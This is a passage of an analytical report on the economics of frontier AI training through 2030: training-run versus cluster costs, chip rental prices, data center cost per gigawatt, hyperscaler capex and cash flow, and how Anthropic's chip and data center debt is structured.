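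These waits are longer than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it expected a transformer to take up to two years and a gas plant to take less than two years to build. A developer that joined a seven-year queue today would get its turbine in 2033. For a run in 2030, even a developer that could afford a power plant would need equipment that somebody has already ordered, or a kind of generator with a shorter wait.

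The delays already seem to be affecting construction. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* reports that developers have delayed or cancelled half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026. This is good evidence of a problem for the industry as a whole, but weaker evidence of one for the largest run. The remaining 6 GW is as much as Epoch AI's 2030 run would need, and the companies that train frontier models can outbid most others for scarce equipment.

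OpenAI's Stargate sites will test both positions. The 9 GW planned for 2029 would be more than enough if OpenAI could link the sites and was willing to give the run two thirds of their power. But Epoch AI counted only 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, so OpenAI and its partners have to bring nearly 9 GW more into service in under four years.

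## What one training run costs, and what its cluster costs

The training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need a cluster costing perhaps $180 billion, though the run would use up only part of that value. A cluster's acquisition cost is the price of buying all of it before the run starts. A run's amortized cost is the share of that price lost to depreciation during the run.

Acquiring a cluster often costs ten or twenty times as much as one training run on it. Costs that grow 3.5× a year take nearly two and a half years to grow twentyfold. Two forecasters who agree on everything else can therefore disagree by that much about when training runs will become too expensive, if one counts the cost of the run and the other counts the cost of the cluster.

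### How to estimate the cost of a run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed public method for estimating these costs. It calculates the acquisition cost per chip by multiplying the chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers.

They then reduce that cost for age. Newer chips do the same work for less money, so hardware loses about 28% of its value each year:

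Value at start of run = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

The run pays for the value that the chips lose while it uses them:

Amortized cost = value at start of run × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 (which is 0.14 × ln 10) is the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when the run begins. Electricity comes on top:

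Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × share of rated power drawn × site overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

For Nvidia's chips, Cottier and colleagues assume an average draw of 75% of rated power. They set site overhead, which covers cooling and electrical losses, at a factor of 1.1 for hyperscalers and 1.25 for others.

For example, GPT-4's cluster cost about $800 million to buy. Its A100 chips went on sale in May 2020, and OpenAI finished training in August 2022. If training took three months and the chips took 90 days to deliver, the hardware was 1.75 years old when training began and worth about $455 million. Three months of training used up 8% of that value, or $37 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $40 million with electricity included, a twentieth of the cluster's purchase price.

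They also estimated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. This simpler method gave results about twice as high on average, which is unsurprising because most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private rates, while a public rental price includes the cloud company's margin.

Only two developers had reported enough to check the estimates. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3, implies a cost of about $2 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from the same year, the final run's share of the project budget was about $1.2 million, between the two estimates. The amortized method may therefore underestimate costs. Cottier and colleagues say its results are generally accurate within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia's chips, which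 makes it much better for judging trends than single runs.

For four models, they also estimated the cost of the whole project. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For staff, they counted the people credited on each model's paper, guessed how much time each had given, and multiplied by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%.

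Sam Altman was probably counting more than the final training run when he said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That is well over twice the estimate for the final run. By the same method, the hardware for the whole project cost about $90 million. If hardware was between 47% and 64% of the total, the project cost $140 million to $190 million.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. The amortized cost of these training runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×), and the rental method gave a similar rate of 2.5×. If that growth continued from GPT-4, the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

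Epoch AI, where most of the same researchers worked, now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. That roughly equals the growth in training compute (5× a year) divided by the yearly improvement in computation per dollar (about 1.4×). Most of the change from the older estimate probably comes from which models were counted. The 5× trend covers frontier language models since 2020, while the older cost trend also included image classifiers and game-playing systems from earlier years.

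The older trend also included many Google models. Google trained them on its own chips, called TPUs, which had no sale price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that each one cost about $5,000. Without those models, the growth rate in their trend rises to about 3× a year.

Epoch AI also publishes a cost for each model, from which the last column here follows:

| Model | Public since | Amortized cost (2023 dollars) | Cost per 10^24 FLOP |
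|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| PaLM | April 2022 | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | $1.0 million |

PaLM and Gemini look cheap because Google trained them on TPUs. The cost of a training run grew 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, in just over five years. That is about 3.0× a year, the same rate as from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The cost of the most expensive runs has therefore grown faster than the 2024 trend and a little slower than Epoch AI's current trend.

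The growth rate affects how soon money limits training runs. If costs grow 3.0× a year from Grok 4's level, a run would cost 1% of American GDP in the spring of 2031, about nine months later than at 3.5×. At 2.4× a year, a run would reach that cost in late 2032.

### Two prices for a run of 10^26 operations

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, which is equivalent to running 32,000 chips for 90 days. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate the run costs about $205 million.

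Other measures of the H100's rental price give similar totals for the run, from $190 million to $245 million. The index that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the price at $2.82 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

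Buying the cluster costs several times as much. The 32,000 chips alone cost $1.1 billion at their release price, and adding servers and networking doubles that to $2.2 billion, using Cottier and colleagues' factors. Big customers may well pay less. Epoch AI has estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost $35 billion when it had the computing power of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power equipment. At that rate, the cluster for this run would cost $1.6 billion.

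Newer hardware is cheaper for the same computation. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, according to BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?*. The site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so the cost is about $24,000 per H100-equivalent.

| How the developer gets the computation | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Rent 32,000 H100s for 90 days | $205 million |
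| Rent 32,000 H100s for a full year | $830 million |
| Buy a cluster at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent | $0.8 billion |
| Buy a cluster at New Carlisle's cost per H100-equivalent | $1.6 billion |
| Buy 32,000 H100s with servers and network, at list prices | $2.2 billion |

The table includes a full-year contract because a developer may not be able to rent so many chips for only three months. SemiAnalysis listed H100 rentals without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. A cloud company that takes the risk of buying chips to rent out also usually wants a long commitment in return.

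Which figure matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to build a cluster has to raise the acquisition cost before it earns anything, and it loses most of that money if demand disappears. The acquisition cost keeps small companies out, and it is the figure lenders care about. A company that already has the chips and is deciding whether to start a run should ignore what it paid for them and consider the revenue or research results it would give up by using them for those 90 days.

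In 2026 that cost was much higher than the depreciation formula implies. Under the formula, an H100 with its share of the server and network would be worth about $19,000 four years after launch, and an hour of its time would cost about 70 cents, but the market rate was four times as high. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every Nvidia chip it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would predict. Even the A100, the chip that trained GPT-4, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January.

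An amortized cost based on old depreciation rates understates what a run costs during a shortage. An owner that trains on its own H100s gives up about $200 million in rent for every 10^26 operations, even if it records only a quarter of that as the cost.

### What a gigawatt costs

Developers now plan their clusters by the gigawatt. In May 2026 Epoch AI modeled a typical American data center with 1 GW of IT power, owned by a hyperscaler, connected to the grid and filled with GB200 systems. Such a data center costs about $38 billion up front and $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Servers make up about 60% of the cost.

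The yearly figure includes the up-front cost, which the model converts into a yearly payment:

Yearly payment per dollar of capital = i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Here i is the return that investors require and n is the life of the asset in years. The result is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building and its equipment. If servers and networking take about $25 billion and the building and its equipment take $13 billion, the payments are roughly $6 billion and $1.7 billion a year. That leaves less than $1 billion for electricity, maintenance, taxes, staff, water and land.

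The yearly cost depends most on the assumed life of the servers. It rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. The high rents for old chips in 2026 are evidence for a longer life, at least while the shortage lasts.

The electricity bill follows from four of the model's inputs. Cooling and losses add 14% to the electricity that the computers use, the computers draw 71% of their maximum on average, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

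1 GW × 1.14 × 71% × 8,760 hours = 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours

7.1 billion × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion

This is 7% of the yearly cost. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2% to 6% is lower because their total includes staff. When they counted only hardware and energy for the final run, energy averaged 9% of the total.

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt run from $30 billion to over $50 billion, and much of the spread comes from different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Server power apparently leaves out network switches and other equipment. The announcement also gave a cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and a typical ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.3. Multiplying the two gives $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power,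 almost exactly the figure in the newer model.

The stockbroker Bernstein gives higher estimates. 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that in June 2026 Bernstein put a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, at $40.5 billion and a gigawatt of the newer Vera Rubin at $47.3 billion. Bernstein measures the power of the whole facility, so its figures are comparable to Epoch AI's $30 billion, not its $38 billion. By October, Bernstein had lowered its range to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Vera Rubin was at the top of that range, and a chip OpenAI is designing for itself was among the cheaper options.

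| Estimate | Hardware | Cost per GW as stated | Cost per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical site | $44 billion (servers) | $30 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | GB200 | $38 billion (all IT equipment) | About $32 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | $40.5 billion (facility) | $40.5 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47.3 billion (facility) | $47.3 billion |
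| Bernstein, October 2026 | Vera Rubin | $39.5 billion | $39.5 billion |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt in October 2026, including land, power and the building, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He didn't specify which kind of gigawatt he meant, and he was promoting a product that gets data centers running sooner, which is worth more to buyers when data centers cost more.

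Part of the remaining gap comes from land, construction and electrical equipment, for which Bernstein allows $15 billion per gigawatt and Epoch AI's model implies about $11 billion. Epoch AI's cost figures for individual sites can't show which estimate is closer, because Epoch AI seems to calculate them from its own average cost per gigawatt. The $35.8 billion figure for Colossus 2, for example, is almost exactly 946 MW at $38 billion per gigawatt.

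The disagreement matters less than it seems to for estimating when money runs out. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion instead of $30 billion, a developer whose costs grow 3.5× a year reaches any given budget about five months sooner.

### Better chips and dearer memory

Epoch AI finds that computing speed per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, and the hardware for a training run of fixed size costs a tenth as much after just under six years. But speed per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so the growth rate depends on the years measured.

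Longer comparisons give a similar result. The cost of 10^24 operations fell from $6.5 million for GPT-3 to $1 million for Grok 4, a 1.44× improvement per year. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million, a fortieth as much, and that figure excludes construction, which the $32 billion includes.

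Rising memory prices are now offsetting part of these gains. In a June report, Bernstein priced a Vera Rubin rack with 72 chips at $9.1 million, of which $3.2 million was for memory and storage. At historical prices, those parts would have cost about $2 million. Bernstein expected the price of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. That increase alone would add about $750,000 to the cost of each rack, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt.

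In October, Bernstein cut its forecast for the price of the rack to $7.5 million, mostly because it revised its assumptions about HBM prices and the amount of storage in each rack. The lower rack price accounts for $5.6 billion of the $7.8 billion that Bernstein took off its forecast for the cost of a gigawatt.

Assumptions about memory and storage have a large effect on price-performance. A Vera Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack in 8-bit arithmetic, by 卜's account, and draws 220 kilowatts. If a Blackwell rack draws about 120, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin provides 1.9 times as much computation as a gigawatt of Blackwell. At June's prices it also costs 17% more, so each dollar buys about 1.6 times as much computation as it does with Blackwell. At October's prices each dollar buys nearly twice as much.

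Nvidia's profit margin affects the cost too. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports an earlier Bernstein estimate, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks if a developer used custom chips from a supplier with a margin of around 50%. This is a one-time saving, equal to about five months of normal progress in price-performance.

Developers who rent their chips haven't seen an improvement lately, because rents rose during 2026. By late November a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100, although it is only about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The H200, which does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has more memory, rented for $6.88. These prices are volatile (the H200's rose 15% in one week), but they suggest customers are paying for memory, which matters most when serving users. Developers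 who mainly want cheap arithmetic for training might be better off with the H100.

### The final run is a small part of the budget

A company with $205 million for a run of 10^26 operations would still need far more money to produce a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. By its estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on serving its users, while the final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million.

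The largest of these was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. This cost is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the run took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because the chips would then have averaged only about a tenth of their peak speed. The run may have been smaller and cheaper than Epoch AI assumed, in which case final runs took an even smaller share of the budget.

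Two Chinese developers had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026, which allowed Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, to repeat the calculation:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
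| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and without that model family MiniMax's share drops to around 12%. The final run's share of the actual operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

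At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a developer that spends $205 million on final training runs spends about $2.1 billion on R&D compute and another $770 million on serving users. The rental price of a run is therefore a poor guide to who can compete, because a developer must also pay for the experiments it uses to choose that run and for serving users, though serving them also brings in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, together about 70% of its expenses, but these figures come from projections that the press reported late in the year.

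A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their publications or train on their models' output. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell whether it holds.

For a company already at the frontier, the same figures leave room for a larger run. GPT-6 Astra's disclosed 100,000 chips need about 0.21 GW of IT power. A cluster of that size costs around $8 billion to buy, but using it for 90 days costs only about $440 million at $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year. The run therefore took roughly 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, if OpenAI disclosed all the chips it used. Epoch AI, in an article about the unusually small training run behind GPT-5, had argued that training compute could grow quickly again if companies had more compute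 relative to the size of their runs.

If OpenAI's budget stayed at $50 billion a year, the cost of its largest run could still grow 3.5× a year for about two and a half years, until a 90-day run used every chip the company pays for. That growth would have to end well before then, because OpenAI needs some of those chips to serve customers, whose payments cover much of the cost of the rest.

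## Who can pay for larger clusters

OpenAI could enlarge its training runs for a while on a fixed budget, but larger clusters need a larger budget. The money can come from an older business such as search or online retail, from customers who pay to use the models, or from lenders and shareholders. Until about the end of 2024, the hyperscalers paid for almost all their construction with cash from their own businesses, but by the third quarter of 2026 that cash no longer covered it.

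### The hyperscalers' own cash

Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it invests any. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. When it is negative, the company has to spend its savings, borrow or sell shares.

Epoch AI (2026) used SEC filings to compare capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the companies' combined capex grew about 70% a year and their combined operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

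The five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. The table compares Epoch AI's forecast for each company with the results, most of which come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of reporting by the Financial Times. Oracle's figure was calculated by subtracting the other four companies' results from the $31.8 billion total.

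| Company | Forecast date when capex overtakes cash flow | Free cash flow, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already passed | About –$6 billion |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | –$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta reached that point early. Some of Alphabet's shortfall is temporary, since it paid a European fine that quarter and built up a stock of its TPU chips to sell. But the shortfall came mainly from faster spending. In the first nine months of 2026, capex at the four largest companies rose 93% to $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Their operating cash flow rose 24% to $498 billion, almost exactly matching Epoch AI's trend.

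None of the four companies has published a capital spending figure for 2027. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than its $220 billion for 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase on its $195 billion to $205 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027, up from $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027, compared with $55.7 billion the year before, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Colossus sites, plans the steepest increase, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

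The big four look able to afford $1 trillion of capex in 2027. Their operating cash flow is running at about $660 billion a year, and another 24% would bring it to $820 billion. They would then need about $180 billion from outside, less than a fifth of the total. But Alphabet and Meta have already used one easy source of cash by halting share buybacks, on which they spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

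If the five companies' capex kept growing at 70% a year from the latest quarter, and their operating cash flow at 23%, they would need about $1.5 trillion of outside money a year by late 2028. Their total debt in mid-2026 was about $700 billion, according to FactSet (2026). Their new debt had already risen from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

Most of them have room to borrow more. Four of the five owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The exception is Oracle, whose capital expenditure reached 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk.

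The companies are also selling shares again, which large technology companies had rarely needed to do. Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion in June, although it planned to use $40 billion of that mainly to pay taxes on employees' shares. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion.

The five companies have promised to spend far more than they have raised. By the end of October they had over $3 trillion in future commitments, with $1.3 trillion for leases that hadn't started and $1.9 trillion for purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of this money isn't for data centers, and some payments are decades away. Still, because of these contracts, much of the construction planned for 2027 and 2028 will probably go ahead even if revenue disappoints. The contracts also make it harder for the companies to cut spending if that happens.

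The $140 billion training system that Nesov's trend implies for 2028 would cost less than two thirds of Amazon's capex for 2026. The $770 billion system it implies for 2030 would cost slightly more than the combined 2026 capex of all four companies, so nobody could buy it without much higher revenue or a lot of credit.

### The laboratories' revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to draw on. Anthropic's compute spending, which is growing about 4× a year to OpenAI's 3×, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). The figures for the two companies are not equally reliable:

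| Figure | Amount | Who it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| OpenAI's compute spending, all of 2026 | About $50 billion | OpenAI's commitment, according to Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | An unnamed source |
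| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $70 billion | OpenAI's projection, according to the same source |

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November. In the first half of 2025 it spent two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 55 cents, based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the third quarter this rose to about 59 cents, and the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million.

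The chip shortage partly caused the loss. Half of the quarter's compute bill, $5 billion, went to capacity Anthropic secured through short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity it buys under multi-year contracts. The quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation program.

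*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is equivalent to 4.7× a year, only slightly faster than the company's long-run compute spending, which grows 4× a year, or 41% a quarter. If revenue growth slows much further and spending growth doesn't, compute will take a rising share of the company's revenue.

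Anthropic can afford that for a time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports another $26 billion of private share sales planned with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These sums total roughly $250 billion. If compute spending kept growing 4× a year from its third-quarter level, this would pay for only about 20 months of compute without any revenue from customers.

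Anthropic's commitments are larger still, at $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. The payments run to 2045 and average about $47 billion a year, not much more than the $40 billion a year the company is already spending. The early years will probably cost more than the later ones.

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because reports of its revenue differ. In September, unnamed sources told Axios that its recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In October, a source told Reuters that it was $50 billion and that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. The lower figure fits better with *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which estimated just over $40 billion in late August.

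On the lower figure, OpenAI will probably spend more on compute in 2026 than it earns, because its annualized revenue was only about $25 billion in February. If its compute spending triples again, it will need $150 billion in 2027. Revenue could not cover that unless it grew far beyond OpenAI's own projection for the end of 2026, so the company will depend on investors for at least another year.

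OpenAI would need $200 billion of revenue in 2028 to keep up with Nesov's trend. Starting from the lower figure of $50 billion, it would have to double its revenue in each of the next two years, instead of growing 1.7× a year. Doubling is still plausible, since OpenAI tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026.

(The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full price.)

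You and Bye offer two explanations for the recent growth in the companies' combined revenue, which rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 after more than quadrupling in 2025. The growth may be a single burst, caused by coding agents that had just become good enough to be widely useful. ChatGPT's launch produced a similar burst, and OpenAI's growth then slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each large improvement in the models may open a new market and start another period of fast growth.

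Anthropic's third quarter fits the first reading a little better, but one quarter isn't enough to show which reading is right. The answer matters more for training runs than current revenue does, because a company orders a cluster two or three years before the customers who will pay for it arrive.

### How Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion for its chips

Borrowing covers that delay. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, most of it owed by other companies.

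The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. The chip company Broadcom, which supplies them, benefits when Google deploys more. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It uses the money to buy the racks of chips, and it owns them.
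3. The investors pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up most of the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

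The separate company does nothing else, so lenders can see exactly which payments and which equipment stand behind their money. It issues three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

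### What the interest rates reveal

The $4.5 billion from the B lenders is the best evidence that investors trust Anthropic itself. It is backed only by Anthropic's payments and whatever money from selling the racks would be left after the other lenders had taken their share.

The B lenders' extra 2.75 percentage points give a rough idea of how much risk they saw. If A2 were perfectly safe and the B lenders would lose everything in a default, the higher rate would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, it would cover a risk of 23% over five years. Lenders also want a reward for accepting uncertainty, so their real estimates were probably lower.

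A2 has Broadcom's promise and also gets repaid first, so the 2.75-point gap reflects both advantages. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of the promise. On $24 billion, the promise would save at most $660 million a year.

The B rate also doesn't show what Anthropic would have paid to borrow the whole sum alone. The B class is 13% of the total, and it is much easier to find buyers for a small, high-yielding slice than for nearly eight times as much on the same terms. The rates show that some investors would lend to Anthropic unprotected, but not that enough would do so to cover the whole sum.

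### Five data centers with Google's backing

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. That would cover most of the typical cost of a building and its power equipment.

A company called Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and provides them to Anthropic. The rent repays the lenders, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, a 378 MW project, the developer TeraWulf promises to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack then leases them for ten years. In return for its partial guarantee, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf.

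Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 class, although a large company backs each. Epoch AI suspects that lenders worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support. A data center earns nothing while it is under construction, whereas a rack of chips can start earning soon after it arrives.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Much of the debt was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so lenders were willing to lend against growth that had not yet happened. Epoch AI expects that larger companies can borrow more in the same way.

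That conclusion was reasonable in August, but it is less secure now because it depends on a few large companies continuing to make these promises and lenders continuing to accept them.

### Why the credit could dry up

Broadcom and Google guarantee payments for equipment, and both benefit from its sale. Google also owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom and Google would have to cover the guaranteed payments just as they lost a major customer. A guarantee from a company with no stake in AI would therefore be worth more to lenders.

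The size of the promises could also become a problem. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much support as the first deal, Broadcom's promises would approach $580 billion. A lender who is confident in the first $29 billion might not be confident in promises 20 times as large.

By late 2026, investors had begun to notice how much AI debt relied on the backing of a few companies. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, told clients it might soon be difficult to find buyers for more risk "from the same handful of investment-grade backstop providers". The cost of insuring debt from Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX rose to levels more typical of junk-rated companies. Citadel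 Securities did not predict an imminent credit crunch.

A second danger is that the chips lose value faster than Anthropic repays the debt. If the debt covers the full price of the racks and Anthropic repays a fifth of the original amount each year, it still owes 60% after two years. If the racks lose 28% of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, they would then be worth about 52% of their original price. Selling them at that point would leave a shortfall of about $2.8 billion, which the B lenders would absorb.

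If the racks lost half their value each year, the shortfall would be $12 billion. The B lenders would lose everything and Broadcom would owe over $7 billion. The racks could lose value that fast if much better chips became plentiful, or if the racks came up for sale because demand for AI had collapsed.

The high rents for older chips give lenders some reassurance. FactSet thinks they support the lifetimes of five to six years that hyperscalers use in their accounts, while critics think three to four years is more realistic. But the rents partly reflect the shortage, so they are weaker evidence of what older chips will earn after it ends, when lenders are more likely to need that evidence.

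The hardest objection to answer is that many loans for AI data centers ultimately depend on payments from the same few customers, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. Slower growth at one laboratory could hurt several borrowers at once, so a bank that lends to ten data center companies may have spread its risk less than it thinks. Oracle has taken on much of its debt to build for OpenAI, and S&P cited its reliance on a few customers as one reason for the downgrade.

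Slower growth would also weaken the technology giants that back neoclouds, the younger companies that rent out AI chips. A neocloud often can't borrow without a guarantee or long contract from one of these giants. The giant would have to honor those commitments while its own cloud sales slowed and its capital spending still exceeded its cash flow.

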